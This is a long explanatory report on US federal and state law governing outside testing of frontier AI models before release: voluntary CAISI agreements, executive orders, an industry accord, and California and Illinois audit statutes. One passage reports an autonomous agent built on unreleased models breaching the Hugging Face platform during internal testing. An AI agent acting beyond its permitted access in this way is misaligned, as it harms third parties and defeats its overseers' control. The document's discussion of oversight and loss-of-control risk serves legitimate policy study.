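# Can an external examiner legally hold back the release of a frontier AI system?

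## What an external examiner is and what it means to withhold approval

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before a developer releases one, people outside the company often test it for abilities such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The legal question is whether any law in force lets such an outsider block the model's release because the independent evidence about it is insufficient. Outside testing is common, but a legal power to make release wait for more evidence is rare. Much depends on what each statute provides when a test is unfinished.

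The United States has an external examiner that cannot withhold approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers also supplied versions with reduced safety guardrails. The Next Web reported that the agreements are voluntary and a company can leave them at any time, that no statute requires an evaluation before release, and that no regulation lets CAISI delay or block a release. CAISI also had no permanent basis in statute. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government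 test AI models* noted at the time that lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but Congress had passed none of them.

### Models, releases and examiners

The law has no single definition of a frontier model. Lawmakers draw the line by computing power, capability or money, and the choice affects when a law can apply. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by capability, such as substantially lowering the barrier to making chemical or biological weapons, and set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, uses money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system whose training cost more than $100 million in computing and which, if an operator offers it to others, earned that operator at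 least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has earned nothing, so a revenue test cannot cover it before its first commercial release.

"Release" covers three stages. A developer first uses a model internally, then may give it to a limited set of partners, and then makes it generally available to customers or the public. Anthropic stopped at the second stage with Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), it gave the model to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Whether that counts as a release depends on how the law is worded. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" to include making a model available in commerce to a third party for use, which is broad enough to cover providing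 it commercially to partners.

Lawmakers can more easily overlook internal use. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Kill Switch bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing.

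An external examiner is any person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews evidence about it. There are four kinds:

- **A state institute** is a government body with technical staff and, usually, no power to give orders. CAISI is one, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is another. techUK (2024), a British trade association, explained that the UK institute was not a regulator and that the decision to release would stay with the developers.
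- **A regulator** is a public authority that can issue orders and impose penalties under a statute.
- **An accredited auditor** is a private firm, recognised as competent by some authority, that checks a developer against a set of requirements. The text of Illinois's SB 315 provides for the audit without the accreditation: large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes it.
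- **A private evaluator** tests models by arrangement with the developer. METR, a research nonprofit, is the best-known case. In March 2026 it piloted what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders examine a developer's live internal systems. Most earlier third-party evaluations gave no such access.

An examiner's type does not determine its legal standing, meaning the authority the law gives its decision. A well-staffed state institute may have none, while a private auditor would have a great deal if a statute required its certificate for release.

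### From access to recall

An examiner's authority can be set out in six steps, but a government may have the power in a later step without the power in an earlier one.

| Step | What the examiner can do | What the developer may still lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive access | Test whatever the developer agrees to share | Refuse, narrow or end the access, and release at any time |
| Demand access | Test or inspect, with a legal penalty if the developer refuses | Release the model, unless a separate rule makes it wait |
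| Report | Pass findings to a government or the public | Release, whatever the findings are |
| Recommend | Advise a delay, a fix or a narrower release | Decline the advice and release |
| Withhold | Keep release unlawful until the examiner, or the body it reports to, is satisfied | Supply more evidence, appeal, and use the model internally if the law's definition of release leaves that out |
| Recall | Order a released model withdrawn or cut off from users | Release and sell until the order comes, then contest it |

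Most current testing belongs to the first step. The developer opens a voluntary testing window, a period before release when an examiner has access by consent, and decides who gets in and on what terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that outside evaluators typically have limited time, technical information and access to the model. Researchers who probe models also risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Examiners who depend on an invitation therefore have reason to be careful about how strongly they challenge the developer.

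A legal right to demand access lets an examiner compel a developer to submit to testing, but does not by itself let the examiner stop a release. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law follows this model. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release the proposal's centrepiece and notes that the evaluator could not block deployment. A developer would have to undergo the test but could lawfully release the system even after a bad result.

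The United States has already required AI developers to report on their own models. Biden's 2023 order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require continuing reports from companies developing the largest models. The reports covered training plans, the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Until the government had written guidance on such testing, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, software exploits, self-replication and a few other dangers. The reporting section required companies to share results, not to run tests, although Ball and Frazier write that Biden used the Act to require testing. It also set no waiting period and required no approval,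 so a company could have reported an alarming result and released the model the next day without breaching that duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His own order of June 2026 sets up voluntary access and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

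Recommendations are the least settled step in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how developers should act on the results of an external assessment. A legislature can also turn recommendations into a power to withhold approval by making deployment depend on following them. Under the American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on November 10, 2026, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and could generally deploy only if they carried out the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

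Proposals for such a power are also pending. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give the federal government this power. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail. Neither proposal is law. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring still considered the scope and timing of any federal legislation uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

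A government can order a recall even without mandatory review before release. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities when the administration's general policy was that review before release was voluntary. The Kill Switch bill would write a recall power into statute. After a reported incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. A recall is weaker than a refusal beforehand because users have already had the model. If the developer has published the weights for download, an order to the developer cannot retrieve the copies.

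### "Dangerous" and "not enough to say"

An external examiner may object to a release because testers saw the model do something harmful or saw that it could, or because they don't have enough evidence to tell whether it is dangerous. A law may permit action for the first reason but not the second. For example, if a statute lets an authority stop a model that poses an unreasonable risk, an authority with only incomplete tests may have no lawful ground for an order.

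This matters more for AI than it would for a product with settled safety tests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AISI said its sense was that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A model that completes an attack on a test network can evidently carry out that kind of attack, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or had too little access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies suggesting that tests limited to a model's outputs under-detect risks. An honest examiner will therefore often be unable to confirm that a system is safe, without having shown that it is dangerous. A law that recognises only a finding of danger gives the examiner no way to act on that result.

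The American proposals differ on whether a model could be blocked because evidence of its safety is missing. Reports of the Senate draft describe a power to block "unsafe" models, which suggests a power to act on evidence of danger. Whether it would also cover a model that nobody has shown to be safe would depend on the final wording. The Kill Switch bill would apply only after an incident, so missing evidence could never trigger it. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the Washington think tank Third Way, would require an independent evaluation to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" before launch. On that wording, an evaluation that cannot answer the question does not meet the requirement. Third Way also wants any decision to block a model to be time-bound and reversible, which would limit how long a gap in the evidence could delay a release.

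Letting an authority withhold approval because the evidence is insufficient raises a serious objection. No set of tests is ever complete, so an examiner can always ask for more. Unless the statute specifies how much evidence is enough, the examiner has an unlimited veto, and a court would have little basis for reviewing it. The natural remedy is a list of required tests with a passing standard for each, but that list cannot yet be written for some of the gravest risks. Khan observes that loss of control (a system escaping human direction) and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI) have no accepted measurement. The objection does not defeat the idea, but a workable power to withhold approval would probably have to begin with the dangers that testers know how to measure.

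### Thirty days and half the tests

Suppose a developer gives an examiner 30 days with a new model. The examiner plans 20 tests and finishes 10, none of which shows a serious danger. The examiner has not started the other 10, which include all the tests on biological weapons. What is the developer allowed to do on day 31?

Whether the developer may release the model depends partly on the burden of proof, the rule about who must show what. If the authority must show that the model is unsafe, ten clean results give it no case, and the developer may release. If the developer must show that the model is safe enough, the ten missing tests leave its application incomplete. The outcome also depends on the default rule, which sets what the developer may do when the examiner has not finished or has not replied. The two rules usually favor the same side, but a legislature can separate them. For example,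 it can place the burden on the developer but treat the examiner's silence after 30 days as permission, in which case the burden matters only if the examiner finishes in time.

The American AI Security Act comes close to that combination. MeriTalk describes a 30-day evaluation that can be extended by another 30 days, after which the developer may deploy even if the government has not finished its review. In the invented case, the extension might be long enough for the ten remaining tests. If it were not, the developer could release the model on day 61 with the question about biological weapons still unanswered. OpenAI's proposal has the same feature, and Khan concludes that its gate binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Anthropic's proposal, as she summarises it, would stop deployments that fail. Her summary leaves open whether that includes a model that has not clearly failed because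 half its tests have not been run.

A default in favour of release is reasonable because it forces the agency to decide by a deadline. Without one, an understaffed agency could keep a product off the market indefinitely without ever making a finding that anyone could challenge. But the agency is not always the cause of the delay. If the ten tests are missing because the developer supplied working access only on day 15, a release on day 31 rewards the developer for its own lateness. A default against release, however, penalises the developer when the tests are missing because the state gave the examiner only three people for the job. A statute could distinguish the two cases by pausing the clock until the examiner has the access it needs.

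## The case for voluntary testing before release

When testing is voluntary, the developer may release the model on day 31 or any other day it chooses. Supporters of this approach see that as an advantage. They want the government to learn what a new model can do while there is still time to prepare, and they think it can do this without the power to withhold approval.

The Trump administration argues for speed. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet of June 2, 2026, says that government should work with the companies that lead the field and avoid stifling them. The administration also treats rapid deployment as a form of defence, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital or a bank repair its systems. On that reasoning, a regulator that held the model back for months would also keep it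 from people who need it to protect themselves.

Ball and Frazier wrote a month earlier that developers often understand what a model can do weeks or months before the institutions that would have to defend against its misuse, and that small businesses and local governments are among the least prepared. They propose a remedy that relies on existing powers. A developer would let CAISI test a model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If the tests showed that the model would expose critical infrastructure to attack, CAISI would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, which is the condition for using extra powers under the Homeland Security Act. If so, the director could draw on the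 Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis and network protection for public and private bodies.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to stop the release or Congress to pass a law. Ball and Frazier think the mass deployment of a model as capable as Mythos would probably count as a significant incident. The word "specific" could still be a problem, because a more capable model makes many attacks more likely without pointing to any one of them.

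The plan depends on developers agreeing to take part, which Ball and Frazier call the biggest "if". They argue that developers would do so to protect their reputations, since no company wants to read that it bypassed federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. They imagine a developer releasing a model with notable cyber capabilities days before the November elections, after which politicians blame it for compromised election systems. A short, time-bound test would make that accusation much less likely. It would also burden the developer less than a mandatory review or an incident traced to a capability that the company knew about and did not flag.

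Part of this incentive comes from the threat of mandatory review. Ball and Frazier tell developers that cooperation is the best way to avoid it, but they also doubt that the president could impose it under existing law. The threat therefore has to come mainly from Congress, and developers have less reason to cooperate when legislation looks unlikely.

### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump made the idea policy in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework for access. The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

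The benchmark is a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a model above its threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others. The NSA director also appears to set the threshold, but a developer that wants to know whether its model meets it must ask "the Federal Government", and the order doesn't specify which official has to answer. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into networks would not qualify.

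A developer with a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so offering only three days would still be within the order's terms. The period ends when the model goes to partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer releases in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the government may have some extra weeks before general release. The order does not set a start date for access when a developer skips the partner stage.

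The government and the developers would choose the trusted partners together. The 30 days give defenders a head start, which fits the rest of the order, since it is largely about repairing software. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Section 3 does not require anyone to report findings when the 30 days end, recommend a delay or judge whether the model is fit for release. An examiner who ran out of time could tell the developer so, but the order attaches no consequence to insufficient evidence.

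Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. An agency therefore can't cite the section as its authority for making developers wait. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give to agencies. Later in June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* mentions. The earlier order, which contains sections 3 and 5, neither gave the government the power to do this nor removed it.

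Section 5 also rules out any right that a party could enforce against the United States. A developer that believed an agency had mishandled its model could not sue under the order's confidentiality provisions and would need a separate agreement or some other law. This is a weak point in a program that needs companies' consent, because Ball and Frazier had warned that companies might come to see cooperation as an invitation to leaks unless CISA handled their information with great care.

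An earlier draft of the order, which Politico published on May 22, gave the government a 90-day window, according to PPC Land (2026). Trump had been due to sign an order on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The final version asked for a month, a change Defense One reported under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Broad acceptance matters because companies are free to ignore the scheme, but it also limits what the government can ask for. Even if examiners need the extra 60 days, a longer window would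 not help them if developers refused it.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. A White House official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the administration had still not published it on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. There seems to have been no report of its publication since.

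The day before, 28 organisations had asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was signed by groups that seldom agree about regulation, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to keep some portions confidential, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also objected that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

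In the letter, the signatories also make the stronger claim that the framework carries a power to "deny or restrict access for the general public". If they mean legal authority, the claim is hard to reconcile with the June order, because the agencies wrote the framework under section 3, which cannot authorise preclearance. They have a better case if they mean practical influence, since officials help choose who receives a model early and could quietly ask the developer to hold back the wider release. The developer could lawfully refuse, although it might hesitate if it also sells to the government. While the framework remains unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether it provides for such requests.

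### What CAISI and UK AISI have agreed

CAISI's agreements with developers are older than the June framework and cover more. The center announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Three more agreements in May 2026 brought the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before public release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that developers' cooperation was more than token.

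NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support. A voluntary examiner usually affects a release by finding a weakness and reporting it to the developer, who then fixes it. The developer might even postpone the launch to do so. The announcement contains no mention of a fixed test length, a duty to publish the results or a right to delay a release. Even if the agreements had such terms, a company could escape them by leaving.

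CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director, and two former officials told the AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An examiner without legal powers has to rely on its expertise and credibility, and critics quoted in the story feared that the new arrangement would let political considerations alter or mute the center's findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money and attention.

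CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. UK AISI can therefore examine more, but it has no stronger legal standing. It studies some of the same dangers as CAISI. Ball and Frazier cite its finding that Mythos could carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network with some reliability, and that finding is public, unlike CAISI's recent results. No statute fixes how long UK AISI may keep a model or obliges a developer to return with the next one, so UK AISI and developers negotiate the length of access and the right to end it. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls the British institute far larger and more powerful than the American one, but that power is technical and institutional.

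### Promises the companies have made

Developers have also made their own promises, some of which give outsiders a closer view than a government test would. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers to test for and what safeguards a model needs before release. It may provide for outside reviewers, but the company picks them, writes the policy and can amend it, so a reviewer can delay a release only if management agrees. Any outside enforcement would have to come from the law. A company that falsely told customers outsiders had reviewed a model might face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, but this would punish the false statement and usually wouldn't hold back the model. A state could go further by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, which would let a public authority enforce those plans.

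In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. The kind of access METR piloted in March could address two weaknesses of a 30-day window. The evaluator would not have to start from scratch shortly before launch, and could see a model while the company was using it only internally.

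An embedded evaluator has no legal power to delay a release. Sanger describes outside experts with the power to "blow the whistle" if they see something going wrong, and compares them to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But those inspectors work for an international body under agreements between states, while an embedded evaluator works by arrangement with the company being inspected. Blowing the whistle can bring in the press, a regulator or the board, any of which might cause a delay. According to Broadband Breakfast, the companies can also limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

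In principle, a developer could make a stronger promise by signing a contract that forbids release until a named evaluator certifies the model. The evaluator could sue if the company went ahead without certification, but a court might prefer to award damages rather than order the company to stop the launch. The two parties could also agree to drop the clause at any time, and the public would have no say. Neither the reports of the September pledges nor NIST's announcement mentions such a clause.

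Sanger presents the embedded experts as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies announced on September 29. In the more modest wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The commitment to embed experts appears to come from the companies' separate pledges. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, the outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

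The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could conclude that they are without judging whether a particular model is safe to release. The accord also lets companies choose their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it neither creates a common auditor appointed by the government nor sets a single method of testing. The board committee is the only body under the accord that might stop a launch, because directors can instruct management, and it could act on an auditor's warning. But its members are directors of the company, however independent they are of its executives, so the final decision is still made within the company.

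Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the accord has no legal force and that Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The signatories accept that lawmakers might later write the commitments into law, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that they suggest doing so only "over time".

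The administration has at least set dates. On December 3 officials met the signatories, who had not yet hired an external auditor but agreed to do so by the end of the month. The signatories also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The article mentions no penalty for missing a date.

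Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other", but competitors who jointly agree to delay products may be breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Rivals that agreed to wait for the same outside reviewer would be taking a greater legal risk than a company that decided by itself to wait. The Defense Production Act may offer a way around this, since Ball and Frazier note that it lets the government set up voluntary arrangements that might otherwise violate antitrust law. However, using the Act would give the state a larger role in a scheme whose appeal is that the state stays out of it.

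The accord also has a discouraging precedent. Sanger compares it to the pledges that Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told him the administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies, so his doubts don't come from hostility to the industry. Sanger adds that the early-warning systems of the past few years failed over the summer, by the companies' own account, and that the companies discovered nearly all the incidents afterwards. These failures are strong evidence against relying on a company's internal controls, but weaker evidence against outside testing, which those controls were never meant to replace.

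### Whether a developer can afford to refuse

Critics of voluntary testing object that a developer can withdraw its consent when the test matters most. A company with an alarming model and a rival about to launch has the strongest reason to skip the test. Ball and Frazier would reply that refusal would also look worst then, and so far no major developer seems to have wanted to be seen refusing.

Meta comes closest to a test case. It launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, and in late June it was the only major American developer without an agreement to share models with the government, according to the New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. When the administration pressed it by email to take part, Meta replied that it shared the government's aims, was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. This reply supports the claim about reputation, because the company clearly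 did not want to be seen as refusing. But Meta had already released a leading model without an agreement, and no law had required it to wait. It is unclear whether Meta later signed with CAISI, though it joined the accord in September.

The argument from reputation has a serious weakness, because bypassing federal testing can embarrass a developer only if outsiders find out. The public learned of Meta's position because four people described a confidential request to a newspaper. The threshold for a covered model is classified, the framework is unpublished and CAISI has stopped releasing its reports, so a developer could decline a test, or leave after a week, without the public knowing unless someone disclosed it.

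Voluntary testing is also least likely to fail through an open refusal. A developer can take part but offer an early version of the model, a shorter testing period or fewer tools, and still truthfully call the result government testing. A missing signature may also reveal little about a developer's willingness to be tested. Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May. Its chief executive attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord, Hindustan Times reported. An outsider could read the decision not to sign as reluctance or as a judgment that the accord added nothing.

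Concern for reputation explains why a developer would accept a test better than it explains why the developer would obey the result. Once CAISI has examined a model, the company can say that it cooperated, and a release after an inconclusive test looks much the same to the public as a release after a clean one. If the government has warned the company that its model can attack power networks, an incident after release would be far more damaging to the company, which may persuade it to wait. But that risk also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep some questions from being asked. And if the examiner finds nothing because it had too little time, there is no warning on file to discourage the company from releasing the model.

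The government could strengthen the incentive without a new statute by publishing a list of the models its examiners received before release, with how long they had each one and which planned tests remained unfinished. Reporters and customers could then see which developers had declined testing or cut it short, and those developers would face the damage to their reputations that Ball and Frazier describe. The June order makes this harder because its threshold for covered models is classified, and a list of only those models would reveal something about where the threshold lies. Listing every model that developers submit would mostly avoid this problem. Even so, a developer willing to accept the bad publicity could lawfully release its model with half the tests unfinished.

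## The case for compulsory outside audit without a veto

A developer that breaks its own safety promises may keep its reputation if nobody outside can see its records. Some legislators therefore want to give outsiders a legal right to check a company's claims regularly, while the company still decides when to release a model.

An outside auditor needs to establish less than an examiner with a veto would. The auditor can usually determine from a company's records whether it ran the tests it promised, even if nobody can yet determine whether the model is safe. A legislature can therefore require audits before experts agree on how much evidence of safety is enough, without delaying the release of useful products until they do.

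Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They would let companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while giving public bodies the means to check. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), supports the disclosure part because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Neither argument shows that companies will make good decisions about release after disclosing the evidence, and they still profit from releasing their systems.

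### Private verifiers and public enforcers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants private organisations to check AI developers and public authorities to punish violations. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, set out the plan in June 2026 as part of the Great American AI Act, which is not law. According to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), every large frontier developer would have to retain at least one "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. These bodies would continually assess whether the developer's safety framework reduces catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

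CAISI's budget is too small for it to examine every large developer closely, but under the plan it could license private bodies to do so at the developers' expense. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would also oversee these bodies.

Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties and injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. A court might conceivably use an injunction to halt a release that breached the Act, but an enforcer would have to bring the case and a judge would have to find a breach. The verifier could only supply evidence. If it complained that it had seen too little to reach a conclusion, the complaint would help the enforcer only if the developer had a legal duty to show the verifier more.

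Supporters of private verification also argue that the public now depends on what companies choose to disclose. Fathom's opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, makes this argument for Trahan's plan. Fathom has an interest in the outcome because it promotes the verifier model, which it claims to have invented. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) also lists Fathom as the source of the state's verifier bill. Even so, CAISI's unpublished reports and the confidential negotiations with Meta suggest that the public does depend on company disclosure.

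### California's published promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects model weights and reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

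The legislature made this compulsory because it found that major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. It also found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", so the Act lets the developer decide whether to release.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to let in an outside examiner. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and a large developer's report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by writing that it used none. The law gives outsiders no right to demand records and doesn't require an independent report to the state.

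The company must publish its transparency report on a new model before or at the same time as deployment, so it doesn't have to wait between publishing the report and releasing the model. The report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and publishing it meets the duty even if those results are alarming.

The duty to comply with the framework can have more effect. Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each model can help people make biological weapons before the model is released. If the company skips the test, it breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A promise in a framework therefore has legal force that the chief executives' pledges of September 2026 lack. But a company has 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, so it could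 apparently drop the promise and release the model before explaining why.

California added two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that AI poses significant risks without effective guardrails and that California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess those risks. His office presented the law as the first state framework for independent assessments of AI safety. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is more modest. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one, and the Act states that it doesn't require an audit "as a condition of developing,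 deploying, or operating" an AI system in California.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive drafts, shows that earlier versions went further. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, although the summary of the draft mentions no ban on releasing an uncertified model. Under the signed law, having an audit done under a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

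The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required. The signed text covers any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California does not require frontier developers to have an audit, so the earlier draft would not have covered a voluntary check of a company's SB 53 compliance.

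AB 1405 also contains the provision closest to a finding of insufficient evidence. It requires an auditor's report to describe its limitations, including anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". The reporting clause names only the audited company as a recipient. An auditor who leaves out the gaps risks removal from the register and referral to the attorney general, after notice and a chance to correct the problem. The law does not penalize a company for causing the gaps or stop it from selling its model.

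### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, had become law by July 2026, when Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) described its terms. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with no amendment after the Senate passed the bill on May 21, so the Senate's text appears to be the one that became law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

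The argument for the audit is that companies should have to show that their processes are "actually operating as intended", as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same size thresholds as California's act, requires the auditor to check compliance with section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the rules.

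The audit covers the company's conduct over a period and does not certify any particular model. But the company must describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy, so an auditor can ask for evidence that the review took place for each model. If the company faithfully followed a weak procedure, the auditor would have to report that it complied. Under Trahan's plan, verifiers would also judge whether the procedure was good enough.

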